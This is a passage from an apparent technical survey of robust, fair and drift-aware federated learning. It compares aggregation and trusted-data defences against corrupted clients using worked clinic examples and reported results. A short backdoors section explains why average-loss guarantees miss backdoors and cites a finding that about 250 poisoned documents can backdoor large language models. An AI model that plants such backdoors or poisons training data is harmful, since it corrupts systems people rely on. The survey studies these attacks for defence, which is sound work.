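Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARFL gives less weight to honest clients whose data are hard to learn. They call it "technically difficult" to tell corrupted data from data that are "just different" when clients differ strongly. In their tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fluctuated more during training when the honest clients' data were more uneven.

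### Trying to do both

*FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) combines the two responses at different levels. It builds on tilted empirical risk minimisation, which uses weights proportional to e^(t · loss). A positive t emphasises high losses and a negative t plays them down. At θ = 1, a clinic that holds 5 has a loss of 8, so it counts 2.2 times as much as a clinic with no loss when t = 0.1, and 0.45 times as much when t = −0.1. A clinic that holds 101 has a loss of 5,000, so its weight is almost zero when t = −0.1.

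FedTilt gives each client its own model, tied to a shared one, and two tilts, one applied to the examples within a class and the other to the classes. A client could use a negative tilt on examples to ignore damaged images and a positive tilt on classes to help the class it predicts worst. The researchers say that no setting maximizes both fairness and robustness.

In tests with 30 per cent of the pixels corrupted in 30 per cent of the training images, FedTilt reached an accuracy of 98.5 per cent on handwritten digits, 96.0 on clothing and 82.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.6, 95.8 and 81.7 for FedAvg. FedTilt's accuracy also varied less from client to client, but its gains on clothing and CIFAR-10 were small.

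The best tilts depended on the kind of corruption. For corrupted pixels in images of digits and clothing, the best tilt was positive for examples and negative for classes. For random noise added to the same datasets, the signs were reversed. To choose the tilts, an engineer would therefore need to know the kind of corruption or have clean data for testing. The proof of convergence requires both tilts to be positive, so it covers none of these runs. All the corruption was random, and the paper leaves stronger attacks to future work.

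*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) offers a stronger guarantee for centralised training. The guarantee holds even if every example shifts, by an average distance of at most ρ, and an attacker replaces up to 49 per cent of the data. The method considers all distributions that could have produced the observed data through such changes and that satisfy a limit on how spread out clean data can be. Without this limit, it could not rule out that distant outliers are genuine.

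If the variance of the clean data is at most 1 in every direction, and the loss of the best model changes at a bounded rate, the excess loss is at most of order

ρ + √(dε)

where d is the number of input dimensions and ε the corrupted share. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and 1 per cent corruption, the second term is 2.8, so the allowance for corruption can easily exceed the allowance for shift. The researchers obtain a smaller bound when the loss depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. In either case, the user has to supply ρ, ε and the limit on the spread. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, extend worst-case training with protection against outliers to federated learning. They address outliers within clients' local datasets, and prove that their algorithm converges.

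In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) address corrupted clients in a version of q-fair federated learning where each client multiplies its gradient by its loss raised to the power q before sending it. An honest client with a high loss therefore sends a long update, the kind that a length-based filter removes. H-nobs, an earlier method with such a filter, rejected 22 to 36 per cent of the updates from the 20 per cent of honest clients with the highest losses, depending on the dataset.

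FUSE uses an update's direction as well as its length. The server holds 20 trusted, labelled examples per class and uses them to compute a reference update for each class. Suppose there are two classes with reference updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), and q is 1. An honest client with 80 per cent of its data in the first class and a loss of 3 sends about 3 × (0.8, 0.2) = (2.4, 0.6). The server can write this as a weighted sum of the reference updates, with non-negative weights that add up to the client's loss. It cannot write the reversed update, (−2.4, −0.6), that way. FUSE first rejects updates whose weights add up to far more than the median total, then those that fit the references worst.

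With ten honest and four corrupted clients per round, FUSE reached 73.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging of seven attacks, compared with 43.8 per cent for the next best method. Across the pooled attacks, it rejected between 0 and 9.7 per cent of high-loss honest updates. But on a set of news articles, it rejected 68 per cent of such updates under the worst attack.

The theory behind FUSE assumes that clients differ only by label shift, so an image of a given class has the same distribution everywhere. A hospital with uncorrupted data could therefore fail the test because it uses a different scanner. FUSE also needs to know how many clients are corrupted. When Sun and colleagues set this number to four on the digits data but corrupted no clients, FUSE rejected honest ones, and the share of the fairness weighting that remained fell from 84 to 61 per cent in the worst case.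 A corrupted client can also stay within the range that FUSE accepts. An attack designed to do this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4 per cent without an attack to 65.6 per cent.

### Which hospitals lose influence

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured which honest clients robust rules discount among real medical centres. On heart-disease records from four hospitals, Switzerland had 30 of the 486 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. The coordinate-wise median gave it about half the influence that equal weighting would. On skin images from six centres, the largest centre, which held 53 per cent of the data, sent the updates furthest from the rest. The median also cut its influence by half, while the smallest centre gained influence. Robust rules therefore penalised centres for sending unusual updates rather than for being small.

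Losing influence did not always worsen predictions. On the heart data, accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 69.8 per cent under the median and 66.6 per cent under unweighted averaging. On the skin images, the median lowered the worst centre's score from 43.8 to 37.1.

Weighting hospitals by their number of patients can make the problem worse. If one centre has more than half the total weight, the weighted median returns that centre's update. On the skin images, this left the other five centres with almost no influence, and accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent under weighted averaging.

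Correctly excluding a corrupted hospital can also lower accuracy. Malkani let the Cleveland hospital, which had 41 per cent of the heart data, send corrupted updates, and compared the result with training without Cleveland. With median aggregation, Cleveland's absence lowered accuracy by 19.1 points, and its attacks did no measurable further damage. A perfect filter could not have recovered those points, because Cleveland's honest data would still have been missing. The experiments used small linear models on three datasets, and the Swiss test set had only 16 patients, so the figures for single hospitals are uncertain.

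### Backdoors

A backdoor affects a model's behavior on only a few chosen inputs, so a guarantee about average loss does little to rule one out. A bound that puts the average loss within 0.01 of its minimum still allows the loss to be 10 too high on one input in a thousand. Similarly, a model that is always wrong on one input in ten thousand loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

Attacks other than backdoors can also do harm that averages don't show. In Malkani's tests on the heart data, small shifts hidden within the spread of honest updates reduced average accuracy less than any other attack. But with median aggregation, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points, compared with no measurable loss under unweighted averaging.

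*Fairis* (2026) considers attacks that make a model unfair while keeping its accuracy close to normal. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of unusual updates, but these corrupted updates lie within the normal range. The proposed defence therefore weights clients by a fairness score instead of distance. A similar defence is harder to build against backdoors, because a server can measure fairness between known groups, but the inputs an attacker has chosen are usually unknown.

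Backdoors that concern rare data are especially hard to filter out. In the earlier clinic model, only two clinics have data on the parameter φ. The median keeps φ at 0 and plain averaging moves it to 4, whether those two clinics are honest or are planting a false prediction for their region.

Clipping delays an honest φ and a planted one equally. With θ held at 1, φ starting at 0, and a step size of ½, plain averaging brings φ to 3.5 in about 20 rounds. If the server limits each update to a length of 0.5, φ takes 70 rounds to reach 3.5, but it still gets there because no other client's updates move it back. A limit strict enough to keep a planted φ small throughout training would also keep an honest one small.

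A small share of corrupted data may be enough to create a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models were trained centrally, with no clients and no aggregation rule, so the study does not show how many clients an attacker would need in federated learning. It does suggest that adding honest data may not be enough to remove a backdoor.

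## Data that change while training goes on

The guarantees so far assume that each honest client's data distribution stays fixed. Under that assumption, the model is close to the minimum of the average honest loss, F_H, after enough rounds. If the data drift, F_H changes, and a model near the old minimum can be far from the new one. Only the single-round guarantee still holds, which is that κ limits how far a rule's output can lie from the honest average in that round.

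Settings that suit a fixed target can also make a model slow to follow a moving one. Many convergence proofs assume that the step size shrinks over time, which averages out noise. If the step size in round t is 1/t, the ten clinics' model is the mean of the targets in all rounds so far. Suppose one clinic's value changes from 1 to 5 after 1,000 rounds, which raises the target from 1.8 to 2.2. The model then takes another 1,000 rounds to cover half the distance to the new target, compared with one round if η is fixed at ½.

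### Drift that reaches clients at different times

Suppose all ten clinics are honest and each holds the value 1, until a new procedure changes it to 5. If they all switch in the same round, they agree both before and after the change, so the spread among honest clinics stays at 0. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all follow the change at the same speed.

If the clinics switch one at a time, no single model fits them all during the transition. When five have switched, the average is 3, every clinic has a loss of 2, and the spread has risen from 0 to 4. Robust rules also lag. The median stays at 1 until half the clinics have switched, and a trimmed mean with f = 2 discards the first two to switch.

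*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in satellite images from five world regions over 16 years, which a model must classify by type of building or land use. In Africa the mix of classes changed quickly, with fewer places of worship and more single-family houses, while the worldwide mix changed slowly. A server that monitored only the worldwide mix would therefore have had little to detect. After 2014, a model trained on all regions correctly classified 48 per cent of African images and 66 per cent of the others.

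### Starting and merging models

Their method, FedDrift, looks for drift at each client and keeps a separate model for each distribution, or concept, that it finds. Whenever new data arrive, it does the following:

1. Each client computes the loss of every existing model on its new data.
2. If the lowest of these losses exceeds the lowest loss at the previous time step by more than a threshold δ, the client starts a model of its own. Otherwise it joins the model with the lowest loss.
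3. The server collects Lᵢⱼ, the loss of model i on data from the clients of model j. The distance between the two models is the largest of Lᵢⱼ − Lᵢᵢ, Lⱼᵢ − Lⱼⱼ and 0.
4. While any two models are closer than δ, the server merges the closest pair by averaging them, weighted by their amounts of data.
5. Each group of clients trains its model by FedAvg.

In the clinic example with δ = 1, the first clinic to switch has its loss jump from 0 to 8, so it starts a new model, which settles at 5. The next clinic to switch joins this model because it fits. If one clinic moves to 5 and another to 9 at the same time, their models are a distance of 8 apart and stay separate. A simpler version, FedDrift-Eager, would put both clinics on one new model at 7, which fits neither.

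The test in step 2 can miss slow drift because it compares only neighbouring time steps. If a clinic's data rise from 1 to 5 by 0.1 per step while the other clinics keep the model near 1, that clinic's loss also grows to 8, but never by more than 0.4 in one step.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested FedDrift on artificial drift, with ten clients over ten time steps, and on the satellite images, with one client per region. SINE and SEA are artificial datasets made for drift research. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. It excludes the moments when artificial drift occurs, because no method could have adapted yet.

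| Test | FedAvg | Newest data only | FedDrift-Eager | FedDrift | True groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINE, two concepts | 52.1 | 86.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| SEA, two concepts | 86.5 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| Digits, two concepts | 87.4 | 92.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Digits, four concepts | 83.0 | 81.4 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Satellite images | 58.6 | 58.9 | 61.8 | 64.8 | – |

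FedDrift did almost as well as training with the true groups known, although on SEA this was no better than discarding old data. In the test with four concepts, six clients drifted at the third time step. Five started new models and one did not detect the change, but two steps later the server had merged the models into one per concept. On the satellite images, the client for Africa switched in 2014 to a model that the client for Oceania had started earlier, so a client can reuse what another has learned.

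The method takes a lot of communication and computation, because every client receives and tests every model. It also weakens privacy. When a client starts its own model, all the other clients receive a model trained only on that client's data.

### When the losses mislead the server

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, warn that FedDrift may fail to merge models of the same concept when clients also differ in other ways. Suppose two hospitals diagnose by the same rule, but one sees mostly fractures and the other mostly tumours. A model trained at the first does badly on the second's scans because it has seen few tumours. FedDrift may mistake this high loss for a difference in concept and keep the hospitals' models separate, so each model trains on only part of the useful data.

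They gave 20 clients uneven class proportions (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5) and, at round 100, swapped pairs of labels at different groups of clients. FedDrift then scored 48.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.0 for FedAvg, and 34.2 against 49.7 on CINIC-10, another set of photographs. Without drift, the two methods had been level on both. But on pictures of clothing, FedDrift scored 79.0 per cent after the swap, compared with 67.8 for FedAvg. FedDrift can therefore work well even with uneven classes, and these scores alone do not show how much of its shortfall on photographs came from failed merging.

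Their own method, FedCCFA, compares parameters instead of losses. All clients share the layers that extract features from an image and differ only in the last layer, the classifier. For the comparison, each client starts from the same classifier and trains it briefly on five examples of every class, which removes the effect of uneven class sizes. The server then groups the trained classifiers class by class, so two clients that disagree about one label can still share what they learn about the rest. FedCCFA reached 77.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the swap. In a run with 100 clients, accuracy was 73.2 per cent with the balanced examples and 68.4 per cent when the server compared the clients' ordinary classifiers.

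### Which old data to keep

A client that detects drift has to decide what to do with its old data. *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) separates real drift, where P(y | x) changes, from virtual drift, where P(x) changes, and label drift, where P(y) changes. The old labels are misleading after real drift but may still be useful after the other two.

For each class, a client averages the model's outputs over its examples and sends these averages to the server as a prototype of its data. The server clusters the prototypes, choosing the number of clusters that separates them best. Each client then checks which cluster centre is nearest to its current prototype and which is nearest to the prototype of its previous data. If the two centres differ, the client has undergone real drift and trains only on its new data. Otherwise, it trains on both old and new data.

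The tests ran for six time steps, with changing labels and class proportions, and with images rotated by a further 120 degrees at each step. FedDAA averaged 66.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2 for FedDrift and 66.6 for a version given the true groups. FedDAA's advantage over FedDrift came mostly from staying accurate on rotations seen earlier. At the last step, both methods scored between 69 and 72 per cent on images with the current rotation. On upright images, last seen two steps earlier, FedDAA scored 60 to 66 per cent and FedDrift 28 to 37.

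Label drift can change the rule that links inputs to labels, although Peng and Tang treat it as if it does not. In the earlier example of a medical test, a positive result is much more likely to mean disease where the disease is common. If an epidemic makes the disease common at a clinic, the average output for ill patients and for healthy ones stays the same, so the prototype does not change. The clinic then keeps training on records that now understate the risk.

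### Matching clients to models by their data

Feroma, the method proposed in Li and colleagues' 2026 paper on shifts and drifts, does not use a drift alarm. In every round, each client summarises its data in a short list of statistics, called its profile, and adds noise for privacy. The server compares this profile with the profiles from the previous round and gives the client a weighted average of that round's models. Each model's weight is proportional to e^(−distance), where distance is measured between the client's profile and the profile associated with that model. The server can drop weights below a threshold.

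Suppose the clinics' own numbers are their profiles, and a third clinic has just moved from 1 to 5. The two clinics that already held 5 are at distance 0 from it, and the eight that held 1, counting its own old value, are at distance 4. The two models at 5 receive 93 per cent of the weight, so the clinic in effect changes groups without anyone deciding that it drifted. It starts the round at 4.7, or at 5 if the server drops the small weights.

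Li and colleagues averaged their results over several kinds of shift, three levels of severity and three frequencies of drift.

| Dataset | FedAvg (%) | FedDrift (%) | Feroma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 71.8 | 57.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 44.2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 59.1 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 41.0 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

The large gains over FedDrift are on datasets with artificial shifts. On the last two datasets, which keep their natural differences, the methods' results are within the reported margins of each other. In some of the artificial tests, drift occurred as often as every round, which leaves FedDrift little time to train and merge new models.

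Feroma keeps only the models from the latest round, so if a winter pattern is absent from the final round, no model for it remains when winter returns. The profile of a new client without labels describes only its inputs, so two such hospitals with the same scans but different diagnostic rules would receive the same model. Li and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to tell such clients apart.

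### Periodic, gradual and random drift

In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025) study the long-run error that drift causes. In their model, all clients share one distribution, which moves among D possibilities. The probability of each next distribution depends only on the current one. After each move, the clients keep using the old model for a fraction τ₂ of the period, until a new one is ready.

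Their bound on the error has two ingredients. One is how much the model depends on any single training example, which shrinks as data accumulate. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, which more data cannot reduce. With ample data, the bound is proportional to the average of

(1 − τ₂)(1 − α) · d(previous, current) + τ₂ · [α · d(current, next) + (1 − α) · d(previous, next)]

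where d is the square root of the divergence and α is the weight of current data in training, with the rest on previous data. A higher α and faster retraining both lower the bound.

To compare drift patterns, the researchers place the distributions in a row at equal intervals, so that d is proportional to the number of places between two distributions. Under periodic drift, the data keep their current distribution with probability p and otherwise move one place forward, returning from the last place to the first. Under gradual drift, they move forward with probability p and otherwise back. Under random drift, they move to any place with equal probability. The researchers conclude that, for small p, random drift has the highest bound and gradual drift the lowest.

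The second half of that ranking is doubtful. At p = 0, periodic and gradual drift move around the same circle of distributions in opposite directions, so their bounds must be equal. But with ten distributions and α = τ₂ = ½, the paper's formulas give 2.0 for periodic drift and 1.7 for gradual drift. The expression above gives 1.7 for both and 2.5 for random drift, which is still the worst.

The full bound is also divided by the number of clients, so it implies that the harm from drift vanishes as more clients join. This conflicts with the assumption that all clients drift together. If every clinic moves from 1 to 5, the loss of a model at 1 rises from 0 to 8, whether there are ten clinics or a thousand.

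### Regret when some clients are corrupted

All the methods above rely on honest reports. To study corrupted clients and changing losses together, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, use regret. In each round t, the server chooses a model θₜ before it learns that round's average honest loss, Fₜ. Its regret after T rounds is

F₁(θ₁) + … + F_T(θ_T) − min over θ of [F₁(θ) + … + F_T(θ)]

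Regret is the total loss of the models used during training minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The average excess loss per round goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, but not if it grows in proportion to T. When the losses are strongly convex and no clients are corrupted, gradient descent with plain averaging keeps regret to order √T, or log T with shrinking steps.

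With Byzantine clients, Dong and colleagues prove only a linear bound. For a ρ-robust rule, whose output stays within ρξ of the honest average, regret is at most

(2/μ) · ρ²ξ² · T

plus terms that grow more slowly if the steps are small enough. They show with three clients that linear growth is unavoidable for such rules. Suppose two honest clinics hold 1 and 5, the third client is Byzantine, and the model starts at 5. The clinic that holds 5 returns 5, the other returns something lower, and the Byzantine client also returns 5. The median is 5 in every round, whatever the step size. The average honest loss there is 4, compared with 2 at the best model, θ = 3, so regret after T rounds is 2T.

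Nothing in this example changes over time. The regret grows linearly because the difference between the two honest clinics adds the same error floor in every round. Regret is a poor measure of how well a server follows drift. If all clinics hold 1 for the first half of training and 5 for the second, the best single model is 3. A server that always sends 3 has no regret, though its model never fits any clinic's data. Dynamic regret, which compares each θₜ with the best model for that round, would measure this error, but the theorem does not cover it.

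Regret becomes sublinear again if every honest client draws its losses independently from one fixed distribution and clients send momentum instead of plain gradients. The first condition is not enough by itself. Suppose each honest clinic's reading is 1 or 5 with equal probability in each round, and the Byzantine client always sends what a clinic with a reading of 5 would send. The median moves towards 5 in three rounds out of four, so the model averages 4 instead of 3, and regret grows by at least 0.5 per round. Momentum averages the readings over many rounds, so the honest clinics send similar values and the Byzantine client has little influence on the median.

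With momentum, regret is of order √T, or log T if the step size shrinks. These rates require the weight of the newest gradient to shrink too, like 1/√T or 1/t. Clients therefore have to average over more and more past gradients, which is safe only because the distribution never changes. In simulations with 30 clients, five of them Byzantine, momentum made regret sublinear in a regression problem with identically distributed data. When the clients' data differed, regret grew linearly even without an attack, and momentum sometimes increased it.

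### How long to remember

Long memory makes steady corruption easier to distinguish from noise, but it delays the response to a real change. The table shows both effects in the earlier momentum example, with a steady shift of 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1. A larger β gives more weight to the past.

| β | Corrupted shift, in standard deviations of the remaining noise | Rounds to register half of an abrupt change | Rounds to register nine tenths |
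|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 69 | 230 |

If real changes in the data come every 50 rounds, clients using β = 0.99 report mostly outdated gradients. With β = 0.9, their reports keep up with the changes, but a small, steady attack is harder to detect.

Even unlimited memory would show only when a client changed, not whether the cause was new patients, a new fault or an attacker.

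Storing old data raises a similar problem. FedDrift trains each model on all the data that clients have ever assigned to it, although a client can limit this to recent time steps. Keeping old data helps when old concepts return, which is one reason using only the newest data did worse than FedAvg in the test with four concepts. But keeping old data also keeps poisoned examples in use after an attack ends.

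### One alarm for drift and poisoning

Some detectors make no attempt to separate the two. In Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, poisoning includes deliberate attacks, labelling errors and changes in a client's data, such as those from worn equipment. The server compares the parameters of every pair of locally trained models:

dᵢⱼ = ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ / [½(‖θᵢ‖ + ‖θⱼ‖)]

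It can then remove a client whose distances to the others are unusually large, or sort the clients into clusters. The researchers use "client drift" to mean that a client has unusual data, not to mean the effect of taking many local steps.

For clinics at 1 and 5, the distance is 4/3, which is evidence that their data or their training differ. Repeating the check every few rounds shows roughly when the difference arose. But the distance is the same whether the 5 comes from a regional disease, a worn instrument or a lie. Removing the clinic makes sense if it is lying, and perhaps if its instrument is worn, but a clinic with a regional disease needs its own model. If the server removes every client that stands out, it will remove the first clinics to adopt a new procedure and lose the earliest data on what the others will soon need.

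Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García tested the check on 50,000 synthetic cancer records, divided by country among ten clients. The data did not change, no client was corrupted, and the check flagged no clients. The experiment therefore did not measure how often the check detects drift or poisoning.

Clustering might contain some attacks, because FedDrift gives a client whose data fit no existing model a model of its own. But a corrupted client can choose which group to join, because FedDrift relies on losses that clients report and Feroma on profiles that they compute themselves. If one of the ten clinics is corrupted and joins two honest ones that have moved to 5, it makes up a third of their group instead of a tenth of all the clinics. If it joins a single early mover, it makes up half of the group, and no rule can guarantee anything.

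None of these studies reports testing drift and an attack together. The experiments with FedDrift, FedCCFA, FedDAA and Feroma change the data of honest clients, while Dong and colleagues attack clients whose data distributions stay fixed. A combined test would have to include the hardest case, in which honest clinics move from 1 to 5 one after another and the corrupted clinics report 5 before any honest clinic does.

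## What trusted data, more data or separate models add

The proof that no rule can fully separate unusual clients from corrupted ones rests on three premises. Engineers can weaken each premise, but each change has a drawback. Trusted data give the server information beyond the clients' messages. If all honest clients draw from one distribution, more examples per client make it harder for corrupted clients to imitate honest ones. With separate models, the server no longer has to find a single answer that depends on which clients are honest.

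### Testing updates on trusted examples

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server test each update on a few examples that it knows to be correct. If L₀ is the loss on these examples, an update u gets the score

L₀(θ) − L₀(θ − ηu) − c‖u‖²

The server scores each client's update by how much it would lower the loss on trusted examples, minus a penalty for the update's length. It then discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. The server draws the trusted examples after the updates arrive, so a corrupted client cannot tailor its update to them.

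Suppose eight clinics report 1, two report 101, and the server has a trusted reading of 1. At θ = 0 with η = ½, an update from a clinic at 1 moves the model to 0.5 and lowers the trusted loss from 0.5 to 0.125. An update from a clinic at 101 moves the model to 50.5 and raises the loss to 1,225. With b = 2, training settles at 1. It would also settle there if eight clinics reported 101 and b were 8, because the server compares updates with its own data instead of with each other. The method can therefore tolerate a corrupted majority, provided b is at least the number of corrupted clients. In simulations with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues report that Zeno trained better than the median and Krum when most clients were faulty, although the server tested updates on only four images at a time.

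*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares the directions of updates instead of their losses. The server collects about 100 clean examples, called the root dataset, and computes its own update g₀ from them in every round. A client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and averages the results, weighted by trust score. If g₀ is (1, 0), a client that sends (3, 4) has a trust score of 0.6 and its update becomes (0.6, 0.8). Sending (300, 400) would have the same effect. A client that sends (−3, 4) has no influence because its trust score is zero.

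On handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4 per cent under every attack tested, while an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10 to 90 per cent. FLTrust's error rate was still 4 per cent, the same as FedAvg's without an attack, when 60 per cent of clients colluded in an attack designed for FLTrust.

The convergence theorem covers any number of corrupted clients but assumes that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from the same distribution. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of root examples, regardless of how many honest clients take part. With 100 root examples and a million parameters, the bound contains a factor of about 190 times the noise in one example's gradient, so it cannot explain the good results for large networks.

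A 2019 method by Konstantinov and Lampert weights whole data sources instead of single updates. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) describes it as training on a weighted combination of all the datasets and relying on a known trusted subset. The method gives little weight to sources with a large discrepancy from the trusted data. The discrepancy between two sources is the largest gap that any permitted model could have between its losses on them. If θ can be anything from 1 to 5, a clinic at 1 and a clinic at 5 have a discrepancy of 8, because a model that fits one perfectly has a loss of 8 at the other.

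### When most clients are corrupted

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) points out an error in Zeno's proof. The proof treats the loss on the trusted examples as an unbiased estimate of the true loss. But Zeno uses those examples to choose the updates, so the resulting model's loss on them tends to be lower than its true loss. *Bant*'s own analysis uses one fixed trial set and includes an explicit error term for its limited size.

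In their main method, Bant, the server measures how much each client's update alone would lower the trial loss. Call this amount dᵢ, or zero if the loss would rise. The client's weight becomes

ωᵢ ← (1 − β)ωᵢ + β · dᵢ/(d₁ + … + dₙ)

The old weight helps an honest client recover from an unlucky batch. But a corrupted client could build up weight and then attack, so the server ignores any update that would raise the trial loss in the current round. A variant, AutoBant, chooses all the weights together so that the combined step lowers the trial loss as much as possible. Another variant, SimBant, gives more weight to clients whose updated models produce outputs on the trial data similar to those of the server's own model.

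The proofs require only one reliably honest client, and the server can fill that role. For Bant with a convex loss, the squared gradient falls to at most 3δ₁ plus an error that shrinks as the trial set grows, where δ₁ bounds the squared distance between any honest client's gradient and the average. Unlike the error floor for robust aggregation, the 3δ₁ term does not depend on the corrupted share, so it is just as large when corruption is rare. For the original ten clinics it is 3 × 3.2² = 30.7. The squared gradient of the average loss never exceeds 10.24 between θ = 1 and θ = 5, so every θ in that range meets the bound and the guarantee is uninformative in that example. The theorem also requires that the differences between clients grow only slowly with the average gradient (B² ≤ 1/12 in the notation used here).

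The methods did much better than this in practice. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a network to detect heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The trial set was 100 recordings from a public collection. The table shows results for atrial fibrillation. The score is the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that misses every case scores 0.

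| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Reversed average, 4 of 5 | Small hidden shifts, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (with the Adam optimiser) | 0.956 | 0.262 | 0.348 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.954 | 0.840 | 0.562 | 0.027 | 0.876 |
| Zeno | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.617 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
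| Bant | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| AutoBant | 0.953 | 0.790 | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.892 |
| SimBant | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

Bant and SimBant lost almost nothing even with a single honest hospital. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failures to its reliance on an honest majority. That cannot be the whole reason, because FLTrust scored 0.017 when only two of the five hospitals were corrupted, and its theorem does not require an honest majority. A mismatch between the public recordings and the hospitals' own may have contributed. Tuning probably contributed to Zeno's failures, since Zeno must be told roughly how many clients to discard. The table gives only overall scores, so we cannot tell whether an honest hospital lost influence.

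### Whose data the server trusts

Suppose all the clinics in the original ten-clinic example are honest, so the correct average is 1.8. The table shows where training settles when η = ½, for different trusted data.

| Method | Trusted data hold only 1 | Trusted data hold only 5 | Trusted data hold both, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno, b = 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FLTrust | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| AutoBant | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |

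Trusted data resolve the ambiguity only for the populations they cover. If the trusted readings come from the majority, all three methods treat the two honest clinics at 5 as corrupted. Each has a loss of 8 under the model, and this time the server has what looks like evidence against them. If the trusted readings come from the minority, FLTrust and AutoBant ignore the other eight clinics instead.

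Even representative trusted data do not help every method. In the last column, Zeno ends at 1 because a full step from there towards 5 overshoots the average and raises the trusted loss. With η = 0.01 it would stay near 1.79. Discrepancy has a similar bias. Measured against trusted data that contain both values in proportion, it is 1.6 for the clinics at 1 and 6.4 for those at 5. Testing each client separately puts a minority at a disadvantage, whereas AutoBant can identify a mixture of both groups as the best fit.

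With only one parameter, the trusted data alone would give FLTrust's answer. The clients become useful when a model has many parameters and the trusted data are too few to determine them all. Even then, the model can fail to learn from rare data. In the earlier clinic model with the regional parameter φ, FLTrust starts from θ = φ = 0 with trusted readings of 1 and moves θ to 1 but φ only to 0.11. Training then stops, because FLTrust scales every client update to the length of the server's own update, which is now zero. The model predicts 1.11 in the region instead of 5.

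Cao and colleagues say that Google has employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. This dataset is clean, but it will contain little of the vocabulary of groups with few members among the employees. Xie and colleagues prove a result for clients with different data, but they assume that the server holds the whole dataset, as when a coordinator distributes parts of it to volunteers' computers. Molodtsov and colleagues object that requiring a representative sample of all clients' data defeats the purpose of federated learning. They instead assume that the trial data come from one client's distribution, and they account for the other clients' differences from it in δ₁.

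Trusted data therefore also help to decide whom the model serves. *Selective Collaboration for Robust Federated Learning* (Tupitsa, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes this choice explicit by weighting clients according to how relevant their data are to a target objective. A hospital that wants a model for its own patients can reasonably use its own records to judge relevance, but a server training a model for all ten clinics cannot use one clinic's records as the standard.

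### Letting clients test each other's models

Some methods do without trusted data at the server. In *Performance Weighting for Robust Federated Learning Against Corrupted Sources* (Stripelis, Abram and Ambite, 2022), every client sets aside 5 per cent of its examples from each class. In every round, the server sends each client's model to all the other clients, which test it on the examples they set aside. The server then adds up the results and uses the overall score as the model's weight. Every client therefore sees every other client's model, and ten clients require 90 extra model transfers per round.

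The score is the geometric mean of the model's accuracy on each class, with any zero accuracy replaced by 0.001. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.8 on nine of ten classes but gets every aeroplane wrong. Its ordinary mean accuracy is 0.72, not much below the 0.8 of a good model. Its geometric mean is 0.41, so the client's weight falls by about half.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and ten clients whose data had the same distribution. When five clients with equal amounts of data had randomly shuffled labels, the weighted method came close to the accuracy of FedAvg trained on only the five clean clients. In a test with unequal amounts, the three largest clients held 71 per cent of the data and had shuffled labels. FedAvg fell to about 25 per cent accuracy, while the weighted method again came close to the accuracy of training on only clean clients. When the three largest clients instead labelled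 aeroplanes as birds, the weighted method did better than FedAvg trained on five clean clients. A client with one wrong class still has useful images of the other nine, and excluding the client completely would waste them.

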